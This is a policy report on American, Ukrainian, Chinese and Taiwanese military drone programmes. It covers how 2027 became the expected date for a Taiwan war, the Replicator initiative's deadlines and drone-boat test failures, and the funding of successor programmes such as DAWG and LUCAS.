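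Anduril had early trouble, but The Insider's *General AI* (2026) calls Perennial Autonomy, another American company, founded by the former Google head Eric Schmidt, one of the key players in bringing AI to the Ukrainian front. Still, Western makers had a limited effect on the battlefield in the years Reuters covered. Fedorov said that 96% of the million drones deployed to the front in 2024 were Ukrainian-made.

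### What a forecast war cannot supply

A war in progress tests weapons every day. Ukrainian soldiers could tell Anduril within weeks that jamming was defeating its drone, a problem that a test range without Russian jammers might never have revealed. Taiwan's army received 131 Anduril drones in 2025, but peacetime flights cannot show exactly how they would cope with Chinese jamming in a war.

The enemy in such a war is also known, at least for the moment. When American forces added armour to their Humvees, Iraqi insurgents built bigger bombs and began using explosives that fire a slug of metal through armour. MRAP testers could see this and made the threats in later trials more powerful to match. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) considers the possibility that dummy targets will become a similar response to automatic guidance in Ukraine. If the dummies fool the software, pilots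 will soon notice. Planners preparing for a war in 2027 or 2029 have to guess which tricks the enemy will use.

During a war, officials can also measure the harm caused by delay. Over the 71 months that Rohlfs and Sullivan studied, the Army lost an average of 34 soldiers and had another 266 wounded in combat each month. Gates could weigh those losses against the risk that a truck would break down too often. When a war is only forecast, a six-month delay may do no harm, or it may leave troops without a weapon on the first day, and nobody can tell which in advance.

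The inspector general's findings on MRAPs show that the military can also fail to prepare in peacetime. The Pentagon went into Iraq in 2003 without vehicles that could have protected its troops from a known danger, partly because nobody was yet dying for lack of them. A firm date for an expected war might have forced officials to buy them. According to Hicks and Sherman, officials faced a similar difficulty with China because they felt urgency but lacked the flexible funding that usually comes with a war.

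### What the front does not measure

Soldiers notice quickly when a drone fails to hit a tank, but they are much less likely to learn that it hit a family car instead. If the drone has lost its link, the pilot may not see its last seconds, and many strikes land on enemy-held ground, where the attackers cannot send anyone to look. Rewards such as e-points give units a reason to document successful strikes, but not to investigate strikes that went wrong.

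Rare errors should in principle be easier to find in Ukraine than on any test range. By the formula used earlier for the imaginary drone, testers need about 23,000 uses without a serious error to show, at 90% confidence, that such errors happen no more than once in 10,000 uses. Ukrainian interceptors shot down more drones than that in March 2026 alone. But there were many types of interceptor, and makers keep changing their software, so the results do not all come from the same weapon. The calculation also assumes that somebody records every error.

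Ukraine is a party to Additional Protocol I, so its government must still conduct a legal review of each new weapon, even if the manufacturer is responsible for the technical specifications. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* discusses how a country fighting for survival should balance autonomy and ethics. A Ukrainian commander may reasonably accept a poorly measured risk of error when the alternative is to leave troops undefended that night. A foreign government that buys the same drone for a war it expects in three years has time to measure that risk. It also has more need to, because a drone used mostly against vehicles near the front line has not been proven able to distinguish a military truck from a delivery van in a crowded port.

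## How 2027 became the date for a war over Taiwan

Americans who worry about a war over Taiwan usually name 2027 as the date. The year became famous because of an answer that Admiral Philip Davidson, then the commander of American forces in the Pacific, gave senators on 9 March 2021, although he did not mention 2027 or say that China would invade. China's army already had a goal for that year, and American officials later reported that Xi Jinping, China's leader, wanted the army to be able to take Taiwan by then.

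### "In the next six years"

In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on United States Indo-Pacific Command* (2021), Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska listed a year of aggressive Chinese actions, including a border conflict with India and the crushing of dissent in Hong Kong. He asked Admiral Philip Davidson, who led the command, how they affected his "timeline" for a possible conflict in the Taiwan Strait. Davidson answered that China had long said it wanted to replace the United States as the leader of the international order by 2050, and he worried that it now aimed to do so sooner. Taiwan was one of China's ambitions before then, he said, and "the threat is manifest during this decade, in fact, in the next six years". Sullivan did not ask how he had arrived at six years.

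Davidson could have meant that China would attack by March 2027, or that it would be able to by then. His opening statement fits the second reading better. In it, he said the military balance was shifting against the United States, which might embolden China to act before American forces could respond effectively. But he also inferred China's intentions from its weapons. When Senator Angus King asked whether China was arming out of fear or for aggression, Davidson said he could not understand some of its new capabilities "unless it is an aggressive posture".

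Newspapers resolved the ambiguity in headlines such as the Taipei Times' *China could attack by 2027* and the Inquirer's *Top US commander fears Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2027*. The phrase "Davidson window" soon followed, though people disagree about whether it means the years before or after 2027. Axios' *Taiwan 2027* applies it to the years before a possible Chinese attack. John Culver, a retired CIA analyst who spent 35 years on East Asia, wrote around the start of 2025 that the window had not yet opened.

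Beijing accused Davidson of hyping the threat to inflate American defence spending. The hearing was largely about money. Minutes before asking about the timeline, Sullivan had got Davidson to confirm that he needed the full $4.6 billion requested for a fund to strengthen American forces in the Pacific. The fund had received about $2.2 billion the year before. Davidson also wanted missile defences for Guam. These requests gave him a reason to stress the danger, but his warning could still have been right.

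### The Chinese army's centenary

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), turn 100 in 2027. In October 2020, five months before Davidson spoke, the Communist Party announced a modernisation goal for the centenary. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) quotes the public wording, under which the PLA is to "accelerate the integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization" and to modernise its theories, organisation, personnel and weapons faster. Mechanisation means vehicles, ships and aircraft, informatisation means the networks that connect them, and intelligentisation means artificial intelligence.

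The quoted wording does not mention Taiwan. It describes the first of three steps, with modernisation "basically" complete by 2035 and a "world-class" military by 2049. But Pentagon analysts write that Chinese media have connected the 2027 goal to countering American forces in the region and forcing Taiwan's leaders to negotiate on Beijing's terms. The PLA has also tied it to three capabilities, which the analysts interpret as follows:

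- "Strategic decisive victory" probably means being able to win a war over Taiwan at an acceptable cost, even if the United States fights.
- "Strategic counterbalance" probably means deterring or limiting American involvement, partly with nuclear weapons.
- "Strategic deterrence and control" probably means keeping the war from spreading and discouraging other countries from taking advantage of it.

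The analysts hedge these definitions because China has not revealed significant parts of what the goal requires. They are much less cautious in the executive summary than in the body of the report, telling Congress that by the end of 2027 China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan.

### What Burns said

On 2 February 2023 William Burns, then CIA director, told an audience at Georgetown University that Xi had instructed the PLA "to be ready by 2027 to conduct a successful invasion". According to Fox News, Burns said the CIA knew this "as a matter of intelligence", but added that the instruction did not mean Xi had decided to invade in 2027 or any other year. Later that month, according to DW's *China has doubts on ability to invade Taiwan, CIA chief says* (2023), Burns said in a television interview that Xi and his commanders had doubts about whether they could succeed.

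Burns made 2027 far more credible. Davidson had given a personal judgment about a period of years, while Burns cited intelligence about an order to be ready by a set date. In the terms used for other programmes, Burns had disclosed a Chinese capability date, but much of his audience took it for a threat date. The confusion has lasted. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Burns had called a Chinese assault a matter of when, not if, which is hard to reconcile with what he said that February.

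The origin of the order is also unclear. Peter Mattis, president of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, places it at a 2021 meeting of the Central Military Commission, the PLA's top command body, according to the Central News Agency's *Taiwan must harden defenses; China invasion in 2027 unlikely* (2025). The Pentagon's analysts write that the commission set the 2027 goal internally in late 2019. The commission may have set a general goal at one meeting and applied it to Taiwan at another, but the public evidence doesn't settle this.

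### Able to invade, with no plan to

Mattis calls 2027 "the next benchmark for the PLA" and thinks a full invasion that year is unlikely. Culver similarly writes that senior American officials came to say that Xi wanted the material preparations for a major war finished by the PLA's centenary, and that 2027 was not an "invasion deadline".

The US intelligence agencies openly adopted this view in their Annual Threat Assessment of 18 March 2026, judging that China's leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timeline for unification, according to Focus Taiwan's *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). But China publicly insists that unification is necessary for the "national rejuvenation" it wants by 2049. The agencies think that China would prefer to get Taiwan without fighting, and that its officials consider an amphibious invasion extremely challenging, particularly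 if the United States intervened.

The intelligence agencies' assessment is compatible with the Pentagon's position of a few months earlier, because the Pentagon described what China expects to be able to do and the agencies described what China plans to do. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) presented the assessment as an apparent retreat from the Pentagon's position. Liang (2026) writes more precisely in *U.S. Intelligence* that the assessment contradicts "a widespread interpretation" of what Burns said.

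The agencies said the PLA was still making "steady but uneven progress" on the forces it would need, a phrase that Dawn also quotes from the previous year's assessment. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that the Pentagon's analysts, too, found that Chinese leaders saw their forces improving but remained unsure that they could seize Taiwan while holding off the United States.

The 2026 judgment warrants caution. The public version did not explain the reasoning behind it. It came out while President Trump was arranging a summit with Xi, and John Tkacik, a former State Department analyst, suspected that it was written to avoid upsetting Beijing, though he thought its broad conclusion was probably right. The judgment also describes current plans, which Xi could change in a day, even though China needs years to build landing ships.

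### The case for staying worried

Several critics of the assessment accept that China may have no set date and think this makes the danger harder to dismiss. Carl Schuster, a retired naval officer with long experience of intelligence work in Asia, told The Washington Times that Beijing might decide "the moment is now" between 2027 and 2030. He compared the assessment with Western thinking before Pearl Harbor, when most analysts believed Japan was too risk-averse to strike so far away. Randy Schriver, a former Pentagon official, said Xi could decide that the war with Iran had distracted the United States and used up its munitions, and asked who in the Chinese system would tell him "that's a bad idea."

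Schriver's question also complicates the argument that Xi made an invasion less likely in the near term by removing many of his most senior commanders. Yang reports in *The US is re-evaluating the threat of Chinese military action in Taiwan* that Amanda Hsiao, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, thinks the removals in effect ruled out an invasion for two years or more. Hsiao was speaking in March 2026, so an attack would be unlikely until 2028. An army without experienced leaders is less able to invade, but the officers who remain may also be less willing to tell Xi that an invasion would fail.

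James Fanell, a former intelligence chief of the US Pacific Fleet, went further and called the assessment "blatantly wrong". He said that Xi and his predecessor had ordered the PLA to be capable of taking Taiwan by 2020, and that an attack was now increasingly likely. If he is right about the order, China has gone six years past an earlier capability date without invading. That is some evidence that capability dates are a poor guide to when a war will start, though they may still reflect China's ambitions.

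Admiral Sam Paparo, who now commands American forces in the Pacific, said on 5 December that he had always been "really scrupulous" about not treating 2027 as a "go by date", because his forces had to be ready every day. He still warned about the danger, and thought Chinese confidence was rising. In the previous 18 months, he said, China had added more than 30 warships, 200 modern fighters and over 800 ballistic missiles (Altman, 2026, *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing*).

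There is better evidence for a dangerous period than for a dangerous year, which matters when deciding whether to delay a weapon for more testing. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of war between 2027 and 2030, and that a drone due at the start of 2027 arrives six months late. If all of the risk fell in those six months, the delay would mean a 10% chance that troops had to fight without the drone. If the risk were spread evenly over the four years, that chance would be 1.25%. Treating 2027 as a deadline makes delay look much riskier than it probably is.

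The date itself may also create some danger. Hioe (2026) points out that China may feel a greater need to show its strength in 2027, as a reminder that force remains an option. Even a display that stopped short of an invasion could lead to an uncontrolled conflict.

### The date in American plans

By late 2025 the American military had spent five years working on the assumption that China was preparing to take Taiwan as soon as 2027, according to Axios. Some American plans name that year, but others refer only to urgency or have dates that happen to be close to 2027.

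The US Navy's plan of September 2024 is one of the clearest cases of a Chinese capability date directly becoming an American one. In it, Admiral Lisa Franchetti, then the head of the Navy, told the service to be ready for a possible war with China by 2027, and gave Xi's instruction to his own forces as the reason. One of the plan's targets was to put proven robotic and autonomous systems into routine use by that year.

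Schriver, a former official, told Axios that the United States had also made huge investments in domestic chip factories with the 2027 timeline in mind, since Taiwan makes so many of the world's chips. The evidence for this is his word rather than a budget document. The year has also become a common reference in budget debates. In September 2025, *Impending National Defense Strategy release raises questions about China, Taiwan* (Shepherd, 2025) used the phrase "looming 2027 deadline" when describing support for a defence budget of about $1 trillion.

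The connection is weaker for other plans. The Autonomous Warfare Command's deadline of 1 October 2027 is also the first day of the American government's 2028 financial year, a common starting date for new organisations. Officials counted the Replicator drone initiative's deadline in months from its launch. The overview of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) calls for a two-year sprint to rebuild American weapons stocks and deter an attack on Taiwan. It doesn't name a year for the attack, and a sprint that began when the council published it in August 2026 would end in August 2028.

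Talk of a deadline has not sped everything up. Ely Ratner, who oversaw the region at the Pentagon under President Biden, told Axios that work on new airstrips, ports and bases on Pacific islands was mostly in its early stages and moving at a peacetime pace. Mike Kuiken, who sits on a commission that advises Congress on China, said American yards were not building ships or submarines any faster. A submarine ordered in 2023 could not have been ready by 2027, however urgent the order. Cheap drones and new software could be ready in that time, so a near deadline probably puts the most pressure on them and on the people who have to test them.

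### China's officers have a deadline too

Under the 2027 goal, Chinese officers have a deadline to meet, much as American programme managers do, but they answer to Xi. Culver, who calls Xi a "tough task master", asks which milestones the PLA must meet to convince him that it is physically capable of taking Taiwan. Paparo doubts that any fixed standard will decide this, and expects a Chinese declaration of readiness to be "more or less a political declaration".

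The PLA's preparations for its centenary in 2027 include artificial intelligence. Pentagon analysts describe a core concept, multi-domain precision warfare, in which AI would help the PLA process information from a network of sensors and find weak points in how American forces operate. Commanders would then concentrate attacks from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace on those points. Chinese military writers expect autonomous systems to be common on future battlefields. China paraded uncrewed aircraft and underwater vehicles through Beijing in September 2025, but a parade does not show how well they work. Some projects will not be ready until years after the centenary. In December 2024, two Chinese companies flew prototypes of new fighters that may eventually guide uncrewed aircraft in combat, but the Pentagon analysts do not expect such fighters to be in service until about 2035.

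The Pentagon's account of Chinese officers' worries focuses more on experience and training than on the reliability of particular weapons. According to its analysts, senior leaders are "keenly aware" that the PLA has not fought for decades, and never with its current equipment. To compensate, the PLA relies heavily on simulations and wargames, and is training units to imitate American equipment and tactics in exercises. These can reveal many faults, but the PLA has no recent combat of its own to check its simulators against. An error in how a simulator represents American jamming could therefore go unnoticed and carry over into the weapons the PLA evaluates with it.

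Chinese officers have also complained that the PLA is slow to learn. It issues operational doctrine in generations, and after the 1999 generation it did not begin another until 2020. PLA leaders have noted that this system doesn't let them update doctrine as new lessons emerge. Ukrainian drone makers revise their software during the fighting, and an army that adopts AI weapons will need a way to change its tactics nearly as often.

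Corruption is another reason to doubt that Chinese equipment always performs as documented. Xi removed General Li Shangfu as defence minister in October 2023, and Pentagon analysts think this was probably because of corruption in weapons purchases while Li ran the PLA's equipment department. An official who takes a supplier's bribes has a motive to overlook a failed trial. It is not publicly known whether that happened or whether it affected any autonomous weapon.

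Public evidence about Chinese testing is very thin. China has no public counterpart to the annual reports of the Pentagon's test office, which provide much of what outsiders know about failures in American weapons. It is a party to Additional Protocol I, but it can keep its legal reviews of new weapons secret. Foreign analysts can count ships and watch exercises. They noticed that, as of about the start of 2025, the PLA had not held a realistic exercise with all the forces it would need for an invasion or blockade. Paparo said that the exercises of 2026 were the largest and most joint so far. But analysts cannot see how often drones fail in tests, so nobody outside China can say confidently whether the centenary goal has led the PLA to reduce its testing.

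### Taiwan's longer schedule

Taiwan has the most to lose if the PLA is ready in 2027, but it is buying drones on a longer timetable. *China & Taiwan Update, August 28, 2026* (Ha, 2026) reports that Taiwan's legislature passed a six-year budget of NT$240 billion (US$7.3 billion) to buy and develop unmanned systems. If the government spends the money evenly, it will have spent at most about a third by the end of 2027. President Lai Ching-te plans to raise defence spending to 5% of GDP by 2030. Taiwan's representatives in Washington told Axios that the island had to be ready "regardless" of the Chinese military's timeline.

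Taiwan is also under pressure to move faster. Two weeks after the drone budget passed, the cabinet proposed extra money to speed up domestic defence projects, according to *China & Taiwan Update, September 11, 2026* (Ha, 2026). American deliveries have been slow. Taiwan expected all of its new F-16 fighters by the end of 2026 but will not have them all by then. An $11.1 billion package of American weapons, announced in December 2025, includes attack drones, but a sale still has to be completed after it is announced.

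The date has become a party-political issue in Taiwan too. Hioe writes that the American assessment helped the opposition Kuomintang accuse Lai's party of exaggerating the Chinese threat to win elections, and thinks the accusation may be partly right. Lai's government could lose support for its drone budget if voters come to see 2027 as a false alarm. Officials who had justified the spending by a lasting Chinese build-up would find it easier to defend in 2028 than those who had justified it by the date.

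Much less is public about how well Taiwan's drones perform, including the Anduril drones its army already has, than about what they cost. A six-year budget gives the government time to buy small batches, test them against realistic jamming and change the order if they fail. If it spent most of the money in the first two years to be ready before the centenary, it could stockpile drones before learning which ones worked.

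## Replicator and the programmes that followed it

Taiwan is spreading its drone purchases over six years, while the United States, through its Replicator Initiative, tried to field thousands of attritable autonomous systems within two years for the same possible war. By the deadline in August 2025, officials had publicly accounted for only hundreds. In Navy tests off California that year, drone boats had stalled, collided and capsized a crewed boat. The Pentagon moved the work to a new group and later asked Congress for about $55 billion to fund it, some 55 times Replicator's planned cost.

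### Why Replicator had two years

Hicks and Sherman give the fullest account of where the deadline came from. Sherman was Hicks's speechwriter at the Pentagon, so both have an interest in how people remember Replicator, but they are frank about motives that had little to do with China.

In June 2023 Joy Shanaberger, Hicks's senior adviser on innovation, proposed that Pentagon leaders concentrate on one ambitious project that could produce results soon. She and Hicks thought a short effort with an end date would help American forces in the Pacific and show people who had grown cynical about reform that the Pentagon could change. They chose attritable drones because the services had neglected them for years and the Pacific command had recently asked for them.

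The budget cycle set the length of the effort. The Pentagon normally needs about two years to plan a purchase, put it in a budget and get the money from Congress. By the summer of 2023 it had sent Congress its request for the 2024 financial year but was still writing the one for 2025. Hicks's team therefore planned to pay for the first 12 months with money Congress had provided or was considering, and to put the second 12 months into the 2025 request. Staff then worked out what the services could build in those 24 months, and arrived at "multiple thousands in multiple domains". The charter of the committee overseeing the work called for 18-month sprints, which is probably where the lower figure came from.

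Hicks saw the five-year plan that began with the 2025 budget as the Biden administration's last major chance to get more money for autonomy. Congress would want signs that the technology was mature and that factories could build it, so she needed progress before October 2024. China's build-up explains why Hicks was in a hurry, but the American budget schedule influenced her deadline more than any estimate of when China might attack.

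Hicks announced Replicator on 28 August 2023, before anyone had picked the weapons. She had kept the plan to a small circle because she had seen officials weaken other leaders' ideas. Her staff had checked in general terms that suitable drones existed or were in development. But they didn't yet know which drones Replicator would buy, so they could not check whether two years was enough for them.

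### Approvals in parallel

Ordinarily, commanders identify a need, several offices confirm it in turn, and the services then propose weapons to meet it, which can take one to two years. Replicator's teams had about three months, from the oversight committee's first meeting in late September 2023 to its next in December.

They met this schedule by working on several approvals at once. When a combatant command, the Joint Staff and a military department all had to confirm that a drone was needed, their officials joined one secure call instead of passing a memo from office to office. Meanwhile, other staff worked out how many drones the factories could build, what each would cost and which existing contracts the Pentagon could use. Hicks approved the first batch in December 2023, and the first drones reached troops in May 2024.

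In a speech that August, Hicks told listeners not to mistake this for concurrency, saying "this isn't building fighter jets before the design is done". She was right about the approvals, because three offices that review the same evidence on the same afternoon have as much information as they would if they reviewed it one after another over six months.

Her reply is less convincing for some of the purchases. Three of the dozen or so systems acquired for Replicator were unfinished or existed only as a concept when officials chose them, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Pentagon's AI Weapons Program Is Falling Behind* (2025). Hicks and Sherman acknowledge that some of the nominated systems needed more hardware or software work. In August 2025 Reuters reported that BlackSea Technologies was building dozens of drone boats a month for the Navy, although recent tests had shown that the software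 controlling such boats was not yet reliable.

Building boats while engineers are still developing the software that steers them is a form of concurrency. It is less risky than building fighter jets before their design is finished, because engineers can load better software onto a finished boat, though they can't do much if its range is too short.

### What a billion dollars bought

In March 2024 Hicks put Replicator's cost at about $1 billion, split roughly equally between the 2024 and 2025 financial years. The plan depended on Congress passing budgets on time, but Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025, which left most spending frozen at earlier levels. Hicks's team looked for money in underspent accounts, and a law passed in July 2025 included $500 million that filled the second year's gap.

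The public budget figures are deliberately incomplete. Congress and the Pentagon agreed to acknowledge only "more than $200,000,000" for the first batch, which was less than the true total. Naming the budget lines could have let China work out which kinds of drone the Pentagon was buying first. When The Washington Times (2025) asked for the total value of Replicator's contracts, the Pentagon did not respond.

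The number of drones delivered is also classified. T.S. Allen, who ran the drone effort at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology companies, said his team had supplied "hundreds of drones to warfighters" by the time he left in June 2025. Thousands more were on contract and still being built. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* noted that hundreds was fewer than the multiple thousands the Pentagon had promised. Defence officials would not confirm Allen's account or give their own. Some members of Congress also had trouble getting information, according to a Congressional Research Service report that DefenseScoop quotes.

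The Journal's sources said that Replicator had missed its goal. Hicks and Sherman write that it was on track when they left office in January 2025 and that they don't know whether it met its deadline. They mention that AeroVironment, a supplier, reported shutdowns caused by high winds and wildfires in southern California, a delay unrelated to immature technology. The public evidence suggests that the Pentagon missed the August 2025 date, though it may well have fielded thousands since.

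Replicator still moved quickly by Pentagon standards. Participants told the Journal that it had cut years off the usual buying process. By November 2024 more than 30 companies had won contracts, and three-quarters of them were not traditional defence contractors. But even if the Pentagon published a count of deliveries, the count would not show how many of the drones worked well enough to use.

### The drone boats off California

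In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, autonomy software made by Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, becoming a potential hazard to other vessels, according to The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen idled. Crews worked through the night and were still towing boats to shore at nine the next morning.

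Idling is a sensible default for a boat that can't follow its instructions because it is much safer than continuing at speed. But the boats shared the same software, so many stopped at once. In a battle, commanders would have lost the use of more than 40% of the boats without any enemy action.

Four sailors were unusually blunt in an otherwise routine follow-up report. They warned of "continuous operational security violations, safety violations", and said Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They saw an "extreme risk to force" and thought people could die unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software's configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril replied in a blog post, "We do fail … a lot", and described its failures and the lessons from them as essential and unavoidable, as Reuters also reported. The company has a point about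 learning from failure, but the sailors had a more basic request, that someone check the configuration before people worked around the boats again.

On 23 June a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the uncrewed boat's engine came on. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain overboard. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson blamed an "inadvertent command" but did not say whether it came from a person or a technical fault. The Navy paused the activity for a safety review and added new procedures. It would not identify the uncrewed boat, but four people told Reuters that BlackSea had built it.

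A few weeks later the Navy held a test to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. BlackSea had made one of the boats and its rival Saronic the other. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that a combination of human error and software failure caused both this collision and the June capsizing, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers.

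The Navy, BlackSea and Saronic declined to comment on either accident. The Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software, but neither the unit nor the Pentagon explained why. L3Harris said it stood behind the product's "safety, integrity and capability". The Pentagon described its tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach" involving operators and industry.

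Another demonstration in California in August also had problems, according to the Journal. A BlackSea boat's rudder failed and the boat drifted away. A possible fault in the launch tubes delayed the launch of an Anduril drone. On several boats, software misidentified objects or failed to identify them. A wrong identification on a reconnaissance boat produces a bad report that someone may still correct, but the same software could attack the wrong ship if engineers later gave it control of a weapon.

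### Did the deadline lead to bad choices?

Some participants thought the August demonstration was a success and regarded mishaps as part of taking risks. They had a reasonable case. None of the reported failures killed anyone. Replicator also put boats from competing companies into large exercises in 2025, and the Navy learned that the boats did not work well together. Without a deadline, it might have learned this years later, after buying many more boats, or in a war.

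But people familiar with the programme also told the Journal that the Defense Innovation Unit had not rigorously tested drones and software before acquiring them. The unit did not answer the newspaper's questions. If that account is right, Replicator's exercises were exposing faults that testers could have found before the Pentagon bought the equipment. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, which favours a more restrained American foreign policy, called the delays "totally predictable" in Responsible Statecraft. He thought the real issue was how to test new technology adequately, not how quickly officials could announce it.

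The deadline had its clearest effect on the Switchblade, a loitering munition made by AeroVironment. An Army intelligence centre had suggested that the drone would be vulnerable where an enemy jammed communications, as Russia does in Ukraine and China probably would around Taiwan. AeroVironment said it had greatly improved the drone after years of work in Ukraine. But the Army declined to buy the newer models for Replicator because they would have caused delays, according to the Journal's sources. It accepted an older model instead, at around $100,000 each. That could have been sensible if war had been likely within months, because a drone that is easy to jam is better than none, but it is harder to defend when the deadline came from a budget cycle.

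The evidence on BlackSea's boats is weaker. The Pentagon bought hundreds of them, although they were not designed for complex, long-range missions in the Pacific. The Journal's sources blamed Navy officers who pushed for the boats without understanding their limits, and said the military repeatedly changed the software, which added cost and delay. Hicks and Sherman recall that at the committee's first meeting some service leaders wanted more market research before they chose anything, but they had less than three months. More research might have exposed the boats' limits, but nobody has shown that it would have changed the Navy officers' minds.

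The unfinished systems are harder to explain, because a short deadline should have ruled them out, as the strict schedule for MRAP armoured vehicles did in Iraq. Some people involved in Replicator told the Journal that the services had pushed for systems that weren't ready to field. Another likely reason is that no company had finished what the Pentagon wanted, which was drones that could work together even when different companies had made them. The Pentagon struggled to find software that could control such a group. In a 2024 exercise called Project Kahuna, drones linked by Anduril's software sometimes had trouble coordinating once they were out of their operator's sight.

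This software also came late in the schedule. Hicks did not approve the second batch of systems, which focused much more on communications and control software, until the summer of 2024, leaving about a year for the hardest technical part of the programme. Late budgets made the schedule tighter, because Congress could delay the money without moving the delivery date.

The goal was also difficult. Ukraine's drone boats are mostly remote-controlled and cost close to $250,000 each. The American Navy wanted boats that could move in swarms without human command, at up to a few million dollars each. The programme would probably have had software failures on any timetable. The deadline seems to have made some choices worse, most clearly with the Switchblade, and exposed other failures sooner.

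### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

Around the time Replicator's two years ran out, Pentagon leaders moved it to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, or DAWG, a new division of Special Operations Command. They worried that it was moving too slowly, according to the Journal. Replicator 2, a separate effort that buys defences against small drones, went to an Army-led task force.

In September 2025 DAWG had less than two years to deliver the drones the Pentagon said it needed, which puts its deadline in 2027. The Journal's sources linked that deadline directly to readiness for a war in the Pacific. Replicator's original date came mostly from the budget cycle, but its successor's date looks much more like a response to China's 2027 goal.

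That December, Admiral Paparo, whose forces in the Pacific were Replicator's main customer, said the programme was "very much alive" and that his command was using it in live exercises. But DAWG has different priorities. Defense One (2026) reports that it focuses on software that engineers can load onto any cheap drone. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, called the group a "pathfinder" that works inside private technology companies, tests tools for coordinating drones and gives the companies feedback from combat.

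Common software could make testing more efficient, because some test results from one drone would apply to the next. Testers would still have to examine each combination of software and hardware, since a classifier that works with one camera may not work with another. A fault in shared software can also affect many vehicles at once, as the Navy found when its boats idled together in May.

Some members of Congress doubt that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, is adequate for thousands of drones operating at once. If an operator supervises 1,000 drones and each needs one decision an hour, a request arrives every 3.6 seconds on average. An operator who has to answer that quickly may approve nearly all the requests. The Pentagon could add operators or require fewer decisions, but requiring fewer would shift more of the judgment about targets to the people who wrote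 and tested the software.

### Trials before orders

In July 2025 Hegseth set another deadline in a memo called "Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance". He told the services to treat small drones as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft, and to give every squad cheap, expendable ones by the end of September 2026. In November Daniel Driscoll, the Army secretary, said the Army wanted to buy at least a million drones over the next two to three years.

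The resulting Drone Dominance programme has a better order of events than Replicator did, because troops fly the companies' drones before the Pentagon places orders with the best performers. The Pentagon planned four rounds of these trials, called Gauntlets, beginning in February 2026. The first round was to lead to 30,000 drones at about $5,000 each. By the last, the Pentagon wanted 150,000 drones from fewer companies at about $2,300 each.

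Under this plan, companies have to demonstrate their drones to ordinary users before they get an order, and an early winner can lose the next round. Most of these drones also have a pilot who chooses the target, so testers do not have to assess how well software would choose it. But a competition only shows which drone did best on the course, and all the entrants may be vulnerable to jamming that the course does not include.

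### LUCAS goes to war

The Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, or LUCAS, reached combat fastest. It is a one-way attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed-136 and costs about $35,000. Its maker, SpektreWorks, had already built a Shahed lookalike as a practice target for air defence crews. The Pentagon showed LUCAS publicly in July 2025. By 23 November, LUCAS drones were on the tarmac at an American base in the Middle East, as a photograph reproduced by Hicks and Sherman shows. American forces first used the drone in combat on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran.

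LUCAS was quick mainly because its makers were copying a drone that already worked, the Shahed. Iran and Russia had used Shaheds in attacks for years, which showed that slow, cheap drones could get through in large numbers. The MRAP programme had a similar advantage. But Replicator's planners were waiting for software that could coordinate drones from several companies, and nobody had a working example for them to copy.

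Hicks and Sherman cite an April Wall Street Journal headline that described LUCAS, a drone inspired by Iran's, as America's best new weapon in the war. That is encouraging, but judging LUCAS would require knowing how many were launched, how many hit and what the others did. Combat against Iran is also only partial evidence of how LUCAS would perform against China, whose air defences and jamming methods are different.

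A drone like LUCAS needs little autonomy to hit a fixed building. If people choose the building and enter its coordinates before launch, the drone is only semi-autonomous. LUCAS may become more autonomous, however. By May 2026, according to Defense One, the Pentagon had picked Shield AI to add its Hivemind piloting software to the drone. If Hivemind only helps LUCAS navigate or fly in formation, people can still choose every target, but if a later version selects targets itself, senior officials will have to review it. They could learn a good deal about the engine and airframe from LUCAS's record in Iran, but almost nothing about how the new software picks targets.

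### What Congress has funded

For the 2027 financial year, the Pentagon requested about $55 billion for DAWG, more than 240 times the previous year's figure of about $225 million. Most of the money depended on reconciliation, a procedure outside the annual defence budget that lets the Senate pass some spending by a simple majority.

Congress has been reluctant to provide money this way. In June, Novelly reported in *'A terrible risk'* (2026) that Senate appropriators doubted there would be another defence reconciliation bill. By November, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion version was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Rogers thought any bill that survived would have to be smaller and address the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran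 had left in the defence budget.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, published that month, sets aside an additional $3 billion for DAWG in the ordinary budget and spreads it across the military services. The committee's total for drones and defences against them is $6.2 billion.

| Purpose | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator's first batch, 2024 budget | More than $200 million acknowledged | Law |
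| Attritable autonomous systems, July 2025 | $500 million | Law |
| Autonomous boats and ships, July 2025 | Almost $5 billion | Law |
| DAWG, 2027 request | About $55 billion | Requested |
| Additional money for DAWG, 2027 | $3 billion | Senate committee proposal |

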